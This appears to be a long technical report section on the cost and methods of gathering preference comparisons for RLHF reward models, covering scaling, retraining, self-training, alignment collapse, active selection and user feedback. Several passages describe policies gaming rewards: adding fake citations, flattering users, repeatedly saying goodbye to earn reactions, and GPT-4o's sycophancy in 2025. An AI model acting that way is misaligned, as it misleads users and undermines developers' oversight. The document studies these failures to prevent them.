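Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by about 12% and the cost by $117,000. A further increase of about 12% would cost more than the extra $1.17 million in the last row. Each additional comparison adds about an eleventh as much gain at 100,000 comparisons as at 10,000. Doubling the gain attainable with 10,000 comparisons would require quadrupling log M, which takes 10 quadrillion comparisons.

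The 12% figure is probably too low for a real project, though. Aouad and colleagues fitted curves of the form a + b√log M, and the 12% assumes that the intercept a is zero. If a is negative, the gain at 10,000 comparisons is smaller, so the percentage increase from there is larger. As an extreme case, suppose a reward model gains nothing until it has 2,000 comparisons, as Gao and colleagues' results roughly suggest, and then follows the curve. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would more than double the gain. A positive intercept would lower the figure, but taken literally it would mean that a single comparison already produces a gain.

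The theory allows an increase of more than 12% when comparisons are relevant to only some prompts. If p is one in a thousand, the upper bound rises by 32% between 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons.

The intercept doesn't affect the absolute increase. On the fitted curve, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons adds 0.41b to the gain, the next tenfold increase adds 0.36b, and the one after that adds 0.32b. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and adds slightly less. Whether a step is worth the money depends on how many people will use the model. Paying $1.3 million for a small improvement could be reasonable for a company with a billion users but would make no sense for a research group.

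### Other ways to spend the money

When extra comparisons add so little, a developer might do better to improve the existing ones. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons with one label each and another $26,000 to spend at $1.30 a label. The money could buy 20,000 new comparisons, which would raise the attainable gain by about 6% under the pure law, or it could pay two more people to label each existing pair. If each labeller independently picks the more popular response 84% of the time (one estimate consistent with the agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers), the majority of three picks it 93% of the time. We can't tell from the formula which option is better, because the effect of label noise is part of a constant that Aouad and colleagues don't estimate. But the case for cleaner labels gets stronger as the dataset grows, since the same money buys a smaller percentage increase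 in its size.

Developers can also pay people to write good responses, called demonstrations, instead of comparing responses. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided fixed budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons. They did more than 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, precise instructions and school mathematics, mostly with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As budgets grew beyond that, it usually helped to devote a larger share to comparisons.

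How the budget was divided between demonstrations and comparisons mattered as much as its size. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations worked about as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. At $0.67 per example, that is $3,350 instead of $13,400. But models trained only on comparisons did poorly, especially in mathematics, where they often failed to learn to write out their reasoning. First spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations largely fixed this and raised results on mathematics and similar tests by 15–20%.

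These results are based on the assumption that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1 for a human-written demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison, so this is plausible for simple tasks. At the other price ratios they tried, it was usually still best to buy some demonstrations first and then spend most of a large budget on comparisons, though not when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. They trained with DPO, so comparisons may become worth buying at a different point in ordinary RLHF.

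## Does retraining on fresh comparisons help?

Retraining on fresh comparisons usually helps, because people can give low ratings to responses that the policy has learned to produce and the reward model overrates. A fixed reward model can become outdated when the policy changes, when people want different things, or when an answer that used to be correct is now wrong.

There is good evidence that changes in the policy make a reward model stale. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent and Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents went wrong when the reward model received no new comparisons, and later experiments with language models measured how much accuracy the reward model lost.

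There is much less evidence about changes in the world. A reward model that learned who led a country in 2023 may well give the right answer a low score after an election, but it is hard to say how much such errors matter. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mention one possible shift in taste. Crowdworkers' choices showed a smaller gap between the researchers' basic models than an earlier experiment had. The researchers thought this was mainly because they had changed how they sampled responses, but suggested that the workers might also have come to expect more after using better models. A direct test would be to have people judge the same pairs of responses a few years apart, which none of the retraining experiments below did.

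### Watching a reward model go stale

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) tracked a reward model's accuracy while a policy trained on its judgements. They needed correct labels that were easy to produce, so most of their tasks had a gold reward that a program could calculate. In one task, the policy earned a point for each of 30 common words it used in a short answer. In another, it worked through arithmetic expressions and lost points for mistakes. The researchers trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons and froze it. As the policy trained, they sampled pairs of its latest responses and checked whether the reward model ranked them in the same order as the gold reward.

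On most tasks, the frozen model's accuracy fell as training went on. At some points it was about 50%, no better than guessing.

D2PO (discriminator-guided DPO) uses a small number of gold labels during training. The policy writes pairs of responses, the reward model labels them, and the policy trains on those labels with DPO. At intervals, some of the newest pairs also receive gold labels, and both the policy and the reward model train on them. With these updates, the reward model stayed more accurate than chance and sometimes improved. Policies trained with between 2,600 and 5,600 gold labels, some of them collected during training, generally earned more gold reward than policies trained against a fixed reward model built from 50,000 gold labels.

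The benefit was less clear in ordinary chat. When a strong public reward model supplied the gold labels, updating raised accuracy early in training but helped less later. The chat policies also showed no consistent improvement on AlpacaEval 2.0. These experiments used no human labels, so they show how quickly a reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes, but not how well human labels would restore its accuracy.

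### Weekly retraining with human labels

Bai and colleagues used human labels to train an assistant with 52 billion parameters. They began with 44,000 helpfulness comparisons between responses from a model that had not been trained with RLHF. They then collected 52,000 more, using an early reward model to pick the best of several responses, usually 16, to show to crowdworkers.

For about the next five weeks, they repeated a roughly weekly cycle. They trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its responses. They added the new comparisons to all the old ones, then trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. This stage produced another 22,000 comparisons. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so the researchers gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

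Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without the last 22,000 comparisons. But it had also learned from about 20% more data, with better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained one policy using the 44,000 original comparisons and another using 44,000 drawn equally from the three stages. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

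This is the best evidence that newer human comparisons are more useful than the same number of older ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly cycle, because a third of the mixture came from the best-of-n stage. The two policies also trained on different prompts, and the researchers think their crowdworkers probably got better during the project.

Retraining did not make the reward model equally accurate on new responses. The final reward model scored 74% on held-out comparisons from the first stage, 70% on the second and 67% on the last. It had been trained on data from all three stages, so staleness can't explain the decline. Bai and colleagues think better responses are harder to tell apart. Results from Meta support this. Its helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 matched labellers' choices on 81% of the helpfulness pairs where they called one response significantly better, but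 only 55% where they called the difference negligible or were unsure.

Overoptimisation also continued within each cycle. On Bai and colleagues' scale, each extra point of reward should have raised a policy's Elo rating by 174, meaning it would win 73% of comparisons against the earlier version. Crowdworkers' choices did not match these predictions, and the researchers attributed a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the policy's responses.

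Meta ran a similar cycle with far more data. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that labellers supplied 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches and that Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. Before training a new version, the developers collected comparisons between responses from the latest one, because they had found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on kinds of response it has not seen. They also kept the older comparisons and some public datasets in the reward model's training data.

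With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. The margin was smaller with human evaluators, who preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model on 36% of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts and ChatGPT on 32.5%, and called the rest ties. Neither result isolates the effect of retraining, because later versions also had more comparisons and prompts, and the last one added PPO to a method that had previously relied on rejection sampling.

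Relying too much on recent data made the third version worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers had trained it only on responses sampled from the second version, and they fixed the problem by including the best responses from all earlier versions.

*RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to repeating this kind of training with open models, notes that outsiders cannot fully access the data and training details behind either project. Few others could have afforded to repeat Meta's project with human labels.

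### Updating the reward model without new labels

Two methods from 2026 are designed to keep a reward model up to date without paid labels. Both train it on the policy's latest responses, using the reward model's own scores to decide which are good.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers the policy computes internally as it processes text. Their method, R2M, adds a small module that extracts useful information from the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the response. R2M gives the hidden states more weight as training goes on. After each policy update, it uses the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a new comparison. It then trains the small module and the final scoring layer to separate the two responses,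 leaving the rest of the reward model unchanged. An extra term in the loss encourages larger differences between the scores for each prompt.

On a held-out part of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. The policies' win rates also rose, from 28.4% to 34.5% (length-corrected) on AlpacaEval 2.0 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and from 75.3% to 81.6% for a smaller model that summarised Reddit posts.

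The hidden states seem to matter. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the Llama policy's win rate fell to 25.4%, lower than with an ordinary frozen reward model. They also tried updating only the scoring layer, using the reward model's original scores as labels. This helped a little in chat but reduced the summariser's win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%. Updating a reward model on its own judgements can therefore be worse than leaving it frozen.

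SAVE, the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is more selective about which judgements to reuse. It adds a second output to the reward model to predict the average score of the policy's responses to a given prompt. SAVE treats responses that score well above this average as good examples and those well below it as bad ones. It ignores responses close to the average at first and includes more of them as training proceeds.

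Suppose the predicted average is 2 and four responses score 3, 2.1, 1.9 and 0.5. Early in training, SAVE might keep only the responses that scored 3 and 0.5. It would then adjust the reward model to push the 3 further above the average and the 0.5 further below it. The policy trains on scores from the updated model and writes the next set of responses.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The researchers started from a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and used the same Qwen3 4B policy for the last three rows.

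| Reward model | User votes (PPE) | RM-Bench | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.4 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on a fixed dataset | 68.5 | 80.6 | 76.4 |
| SAVE | 68.6 | 82.3 | 77.3 |
| Pairing the highest and lowest scorers | 68.3 | 81.4 | 76.1 |
| SAVE with the actual average score, not a predicted one | 60.0 | 75.8 | 68.6 |

SAVE's improvement is real but small, and some of it does not come from updating the reward model as the policy changes. With the policy frozen and only the reward model updated, the average still reached 76.5. This kind of training is also fragile. In the last row, one change to how SAVE calculates the average lowered the result by more than seven points.

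Policies trained alongside SAVE did better than policies trained with the original reward model. For the Qwen3 policy, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 53.3% with SAVE and 51.7% with the original. A new policy trained on the finished SAVE reward model reached 54.2%. Wang and colleagues also tested R2M. With the same small Qwen2.5 policy and reinforcement learning algorithm, R2M gained 1.1 points on AlpacaEval in their test and 3.1 in Huang and colleagues' paper, though the reward models and judges were different.

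### What ties a self-trained reward model to people?

When a reward model labels fresh comparisons itself, the only human judgments available to it are still those in its original training data. Suppose it scores a confident wrong answer at 2 and a hesitant correct one at 1. It will label the confident answer as preferred, and retraining on that label will widen the margin. A person who checked the facts would have given the opposite label.

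Self-training may still help a reward model extend its judgements from clear cases to less clear ones, or recognise a familiar quality in an unfamiliar style. But it adds no new information about what people want, so it cannot reliably correct mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training the policy exposes the reward model's weaknesses. However, exposing a weakness doesn't fix it if the same reward model supplies the label.

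The results so far don't show that these models have moved closer to human preferences. SAVE's accuracy on user votes rose from 68.4% to 68.6% with one policy and fell to 67.5% with the other, so its gains came from other benchmarks, such as RM-Bench, which tests correctness. R2M's accuracy gain was on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. AI judges also evaluated the policies in both papers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human studies would be stronger evidence.

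Singhal and colleagues found a similar risk when they used the policy to label its own responses. This worked best on one of their artificial tasks but failed to converge on two others. They suspect that the policy's mistaken labels fed back into its training. Training a separate reward model only on gold labels worked more reliably. A developer who uses SAVE or R2M could at least collect a small set of fresh human comparisons to check whether the updates are helping.

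### How retraining can go wrong

Retraining on real human labels still carries risks. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that repeated retraining can itself misalign a policy, because the policy produces the data that shapes the next reward model.

Training the policy on the reward model's scores moves it towards responses that the reward model overrates. The developer then collects human comparisons of those responses and retrains the reward model. Even if the new comparisons correct the error, further training moves the policy towards another kind of response that the retrained reward model overrates.

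Suppose a reward model overrates answers with impressive-looking citations. The policy learns to add citations, including fake ones. Labellers mark down the fakes, and retraining on their comparisons corrects the reward model. The policy then learns to flatter the user, so most of the new comparisons involve flattery and few involve citations. If the reward model trains mainly on recent data, or is too small to learn both corrections, it may start overrating citations again, and the policy can alternate between the two faults without improving.

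Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse. They trace it to a term missing from the usual training calculation. Write θ for the policy's weights and φ for the reward model's. Let J be the policy's average score minus the KL penalty, and let φ*(θ) be the weights that the reward model would have after retraining on this policy's responses. A change in the policy then affects its eventual score in two ways:

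total effect = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ is the effect of changing the responses while the reward model stays the same. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only this term. The other term, called parameter steering, is the indirect effect through retraining. Changing the policy changes the comparisons, which change the retrained reward model and therefore the scores.

Taking this influence into account should make a policy better behaved if people label responses accurately. Retraining then tends to lower the scores of overrated responses and raise those of underrated ones, so the policy has less to gain from responses whose high scores will not last. The argument depends on accurate labels because a policy could also gain by steering the reward model towards higher scores for everything it writes.

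Their correction, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term to the reward. In the simplest version,

corrected reward = r − γ(r − U)s

where r is the reward model's score, U is the response's true value, s measures how strongly training on the response would change its own score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose response A scores 3 but is worth only 1, response B scores 2 and is worth 2, and γs is 0.6 for both. A's corrected reward is 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.8, while B's stays at 2, so the policy learns to prefer B.

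The approximation is easier to defend than the exact term. The exact term favours any response that would raise the policy's scores overall if the reward model trained on it, whether or not those scores are deserved. The approximation includes only the effect on the response's own score, which makes it a penalty for overrated responses. The safety benefit therefore comes partly from the approximation, not just from restoring the missing term.

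Nobody knows U in practice, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a version that estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If the update lowered a response's score, the model had probably overrated that response, and may still overrate it because one update corrects only part of an error. This version therefore penalises responses whose scores have just fallen and favours those whose scores have just risen. For comparisons, it uses the change in the margin between two responses' scores instead of the change in a single score.

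### Testing the correction

Gauthier and colleagues first tested FPO on an artificial problem, where a policy had to find the point with the highest true value in a ten-dimensional space. With ordinary retraining, the policy approached this point but then drifted away, whereas with FPO it settled nearby. This version of FPO had access to the true values, so the experiment shows that the correction can work when the error is known.

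They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy for 500 steps, with one prompt per step. At each step, the policy wrote eight short responses, and the training program picked the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the original Llama model compared that response with one of its own and labeled one as preferred. The reward model and the policy then trained on that comparison.

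An AI judge compared the final policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The version of FPO that used the true preferences beat ordinary retraining 440 times and lost 256 times, a win rate of 63% excluding ties. This comparison favors FPO, because its correction used the true preferences when choosing responses and ordinary retraining did not. The version a developer could use in practice won 242 times, lost 201 times and tied 374 times, a win rate of 55% excluding ties.

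That 55% is weak evidence. It comes from a single training run with each method, so some of the difference could be luck. The stand-in for human preference was also crude, since it favoured whatever text was most predictable to the original Llama model. The judge compared only the finished policies, so the win rates don't show that ordinary retraining had made the model worse than it was at the start.

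### When is collapse likely?

The artificial problem suggests that developers should worry more about collapse when the reward model is small. Collapse was severe when the model had two hidden layers of 32 units each, but ordinary retraining mostly avoided it when each layer had 256 units. The language model experiment was closer to the small network, since the researchers trained only the reward model's final layer.

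Old data also helped, but only when the reward model was trained on all of it. Storing the latest 500 examples instead of 50 did not consistently prevent collapse. When the small reward model continued training on every example collected so far, ordinary retraining came close to the best solution.

Bai et al. and Meta both kept their old comparisons and trained large reward models in full, so their projects lacked the conditions that made collapse most likely. Meta also checked its policies with a separate reward model trained on public data and saw no sign that the two models' scores were diverging. The objection applies more strongly to developers who update a small part of a reward model on recent responses alone.

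Developers who retrain a reward model because the policy has changed should keep the old comparisons. If people's preferences or the facts have changed, however, the reward model will learn things that are no longer true unless developers find the outdated comparisons and relabel or remove them.

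## Can fewer comparisons do the same work?

Developers can probably use far fewer human comparisons if they choose them well, but the largest savings come from experiments that used an AI model instead of human labellers. Comparisons chosen in advance have diminishing returns, but a developer who chooses each pair based on earlier answers can avoid paying for labels that barely improve the reward model.

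### Why some comparisons teach more than others

The Bradley–Terry correction is small when the reward model already assigned a high probability to the person's choice. It is fifty times as large when that probability is 50% as when it is 99%, but both labels cost the same.

A reward model may rate a pair at 50% because it hasn't learned to predict which response people prefer, or because the two responses are so similar that people would choose between them at random. A label helps only in the first case, so a 50% rating alone isn't enough reason for a developer to ask for one.

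Training several reward models helps to tell these cases apart. Suppose five models fit the existing comparisons equally well. All five give response A a 50% chance of beating B, but they give response C a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of beating D. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs. If a labeller then chooses C over D, the models that gave C a higher chance become more credible. Weighting each model by the probability it gave to that choice raises the average prediction for C from 50% to 66%. The average for A stays at 50% whatever the labeller chooses.

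The 16-point increase equals the variance of the five predictions (0.08) divided by their average (0.5). The variance therefore indicates how much a label would change the prediction, and a developer can calculate it before paying for the label.

### Active selection, step by step

Choosing comparisons this way is called active selection. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind built it into the whole training process in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs.

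The reward model estimates uncertainty with 100 small extra networks, each of which gives its own score. They share the main network's representation of the text, so they add less than 5% more parameters. Each score is the sum of a part that learns from the labels and a part with fixed random weights. The random parts help keep the scores different on responses unlike any that people have compared.

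The program calculates the variance of the 100 predictions for every pair and requests a comparison of the pair with the highest variance. After collecting answers for each batch of 64 prompts, it updates the reward model, the extra networks and the policy.

In one example, the task was to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", while the pair with the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which would have been useless to label.

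### The tenfold gain

Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of training a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Who wrote the responses | When the models were updated | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | After all the comparisons | Random |
| Periodic | Latest policy | Retrained every 25,600 comparisons | Random |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 comparisons | Random |
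| Information-directed | Current policy | After every 64 comparisons | Highest variance |

A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices labelled these comparisons in place of people. For each pair, it calculated the Bradley–Terry probability that one answer would be preferred to the other, then drew a choice at random with that probability. The same reward model judged how often each trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts.

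Information-directed training needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. At $1.30 per choice, this would cut the labeling cost from $260,000 to less than $26,000. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active selection reported gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

All three alternatives did much better than offline training, so comparing responses from newer policies helped even when the pairs were random. Choosing pairs by variance improved the results further. The separate reward model also mattered, since versions that trained the policy directly on the choices were not competitive.

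Updating so often also required a fix, because earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues' policy update multiplies the push towards each response by

p − 1/2 + ε

where p is the reward model's probability that the response beats the other one in its pair, and ε is a small positive number that they call an affirmative nudge. If p is 0.6 and ε is 0.02, the push towards the better response is 0.12 and the push away from the worse one is 0.08. Without the nudge, both would be 0.1. Slower learning or returning to an earlier version of the policy also dealt with the collapse, but gave worse results.

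The tenfold gain comes partly from better comparisons and partly from getting more training out of each reward model. The offline policy trained on random pairs of its own responses. The online and information-directed policies also trained on the highest and lowest scorers among 16 responses, and on extra prompts with no new labels.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their method would match a billion with offline training. Nobody has measured this thousandfold gain. It comes from fitting the curve

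win rate = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. The offline results stop at 200,000 choices, so the projection extends that curve to 5,000 times as much data.

The projected gain depends heavily on how steep the two curves are. If both methods had the same b, the gain would stay tenfold however many choices the developer collected. For the gain to rise from tenfold at 20,000 choices to a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method. If b were only 1.5 times as large, the gain at a million choices would be about 70-fold.

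The measured gain is also less certain because the choices were simulated, and the simulator, like Gao and colleagues' gold model, chooses more consistently than real labellers do. The simulator also judged the policies, so the test couldn't detect responses that it would favour but people would not.

Real labellers would also be slower. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and each round can start only after the previous answers arrive. With the weekly deliveries typical of data vendors, that would take six years. A developer would need labellers working continuously, or larger batches, which would make the choice of pairs less responsive to new answers.

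### Is active selection better than random choice?

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset. They tried nine ways of choosing two of the responses, usually for an AI judge to compare. They then used each set of comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO. The table shows gains in percentage points over the same 8-billion-parameter starting model.

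| Choice of pair | Reward model (RewardBench 2) | Policy (average of four benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Asking about the most uncertain pairs gave Melikidze and colleagues worse policies than choosing pairs at random, and reward models that were no better, since they treat differences of less than 2 points between reward models as insignificant.

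Melikidze and colleagues' more successful method, DeltaUCB, selects pairs in which one response might be much better than the other. It estimates a range for each response's score and compares the top of one range with the bottom of the other. They argue that a clear difference in quality gives a less noisy label, which is consistent with Lin and colleagues' success with discarding close pairs.

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DeltaUCB or a similar method beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed many more chosen comparisons, about 40,000, to match the full dataset. A reward model has to judge many kinds of response, so it may depend more on having varied comparisons.

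These results suggest that constant updating may account for more of DeepMind's gain than the choice of pairs does, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 models of very different ability, and the policy didn't change while they collected the data.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues did update the policy throughout, using DPO. Their active method chose prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then pairs of responses with the largest difference in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. It did not consistently achieve a higher win rate than random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are so informative that choosing among them adds little.

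Active selection did help them with one fragile model, Gemma 2B. When they trained it to be harmless, some runs with random pairs badly damaged its general abilities, while active selection largely prevented this. They tested only one active method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. Unlike DeepMind's method, that method did not measure uncertainty about a reward model.

Tests with human labels are rarer. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which covers simulated control tasks, no active method beat its random counterpart on crowdworkers' labels, although none of the methods learned those labels well. By contrast, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that asking about uncertain pairs consistently improved on existing methods, including on real preference datasets. A developer who tries active selection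 should therefore set aside part of the budget for random pairs, to check whether active selection is worth the extra work.

### Sending people to the model's mistakes

A developer can also save human effort by reusing old comparisons and having people check only some of them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this with 40 million public comparisons. Language models had written prompts or responses in more than 99% of the data, and many of the labels were unreliable.

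The first stage had eight rounds. AI models wrote notes on each pair, including the type of task, how controversial the choice was and what a good answer needed. People then checked some of the pairs. They could use search engines and AI tools but had to make the final decision themselves.

In each round, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the pairs that people had checked. For each checked pair, they then retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked data. If the model scored the wrong response higher, they retrieved up to eight. If it scored the correct response higher and gave it probability p, they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 60% led to four more pairs and 95% led to one.

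The retrieved pairs were labelled by a group of AI models whose instructions included similar human-checked examples. This method concentrates new data where the reward model is weak, but it can find only mistakes that resemble those in the human-checked set.

The second stage was automated. It mainly kept pairs whose original label matched the choice of a reward model trained only on human-checked data, and also that of either the AI judges or the best reward model so far. This left 26 million comparisons. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept.

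The human labelling was cheap. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. That implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels at a total cost of less than $90,000. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so the full cost of the work was higher.

### Quality against quantity

The table shows how the reward model's average benchmark score depended on the treatment of the data collected over the eight rounds.

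| Data used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the small starting dataset. But 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

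Careful human checking raised the average score much more than quick judgement did. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their work raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written notes, and 3.2 when they had search engines and AI tools as well.

Liu and colleagues also report that AI labels guided by human examples matched the human-checked labels on 93% of objective pairs, while people without AI tools matched them on 81%. This comparison favours the AI models because the annotators who produced the human-checked labels had used AI tools and followed AI-written notes, so it doesn't show that the guided AI models understand people's preferences better than people do.

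The resulting reward models also trained better policies. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for one trained with an older Skywork reward model more than three times as large. The project reduced the share of comparisons that people had to check to less than 2%, but it did not reduce the total number, since the final models trained on 26 million.

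Skywork-Reward-V2 was still among the strongest reward models on standard benchmarks in 2026. Its main 8-billion-parameter version matches 77.3% of the user votes in PPE, and an experimental version also trained on reversed labels matches 79.8%. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an average of 85.6 on three benchmarks for the main version and 83.8 for the next-best established system in its comparison. Two of the established systems score higher than the main version on JudgeBench, a test of correctness. The experimental version had the highest RM-Bench score in *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026).

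The clearest weakness of Skywork's model is checking whether responses follow precise instructions. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that it scored 64.1 on that part of RewardBench 2, while a method that writes out criteria before judging scored 81.9. Skywork's model still had the higher overall average, 90.3 to 87.2.

### Can ordinary users supply the labels?

Companies with popular chatbots can collect preferences almost for free. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and users can give any response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users also know why they asked the question, which hired labellers have to guess. But nobody trains users or checks their ratings, and some click at random to get on with the conversation.

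Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate how careful each user is. The two responses come from different models, A and B, where A is known to be better on average. If μ is the fraction of comparisons that A would win with careful users, then

P(user chooses A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. Suppose μ is 0.74. A careful user should choose A 74% of the time, and a random clicker 50%. A user who chooses A 62% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5.

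The estimate for one user is rough. With 50 comparisons, chance typically moves the observed percentage by about 7 points, which changes the estimated attentiveness by about 0.3. Cai and Li therefore combine data from many users. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and how attentiveness varies across users. They suggest having experts label a few dozen pairs to find μ, because otherwise careful users comparing similar models can look like careless users comparing very different ones.

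The method was tested on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, with a reward model making the careful choices. Keeping only the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained policy's win rate over its starting model by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering made no difference when both responses came from the same model, because careful and random users both chose each side half the time.

With real users, the method could also remove people with unusual tastes, because someone who carefully chooses the weaker model's shorter answers looks like someone who clicks at random. It cannot detect a bias that most users share. If people tend to prefer flattery and the stronger model flatters more, the users who choose flattery will look the most attentive.

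Thumbs-up ratings have further biases, because users decide when to give them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots for engaging conversation, reports that users often ignored a useful clarifying question and then approved the final answer. Models trained to predict approval therefore favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or saying goodbye.

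A policy can learn to exploit patterns in user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "Love" reactions. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% under the strongest version of this training, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. Giving the reactions less weight limited the problem but didn't eliminate it.

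### The GPT-4o sycophancy failure

The best-known failure involving user feedback happened in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

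Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. It counted thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between responses, so flattery that earned a higher reward in training could also improve the trial's results. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when test results are good.

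The incident shows that a large supply of free labels can make a model worse if the people giving them share a bias. It doesn't show how much harm the ratings did on their own, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated these causes.

User feedback is safer as a guide to which conversations need careful labelling. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a developer could send those conversations to trained labellers, with users' permission, instead of rewarding the policy for avoiding the rating. *CharacterFlywheel* describes using predicted user reactions only as additional scores for ranking responses in rejection sampling. Its developers decided against using them as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, partly because an experiment had failed.

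## Can AI judgements replace human ones?

AI judgements can already replace human ones for much routine labelling of comparisons. In tests on summaries and conversation, people liked the outputs of policies trained on AI labels about as much as those of policies trained on human labels, and AI labels cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much. But a language model tends to repeat its mistakes, so buying more of its labels doesn't correct them. A policy trained against an AI judge for long enough can also learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly rates highly.

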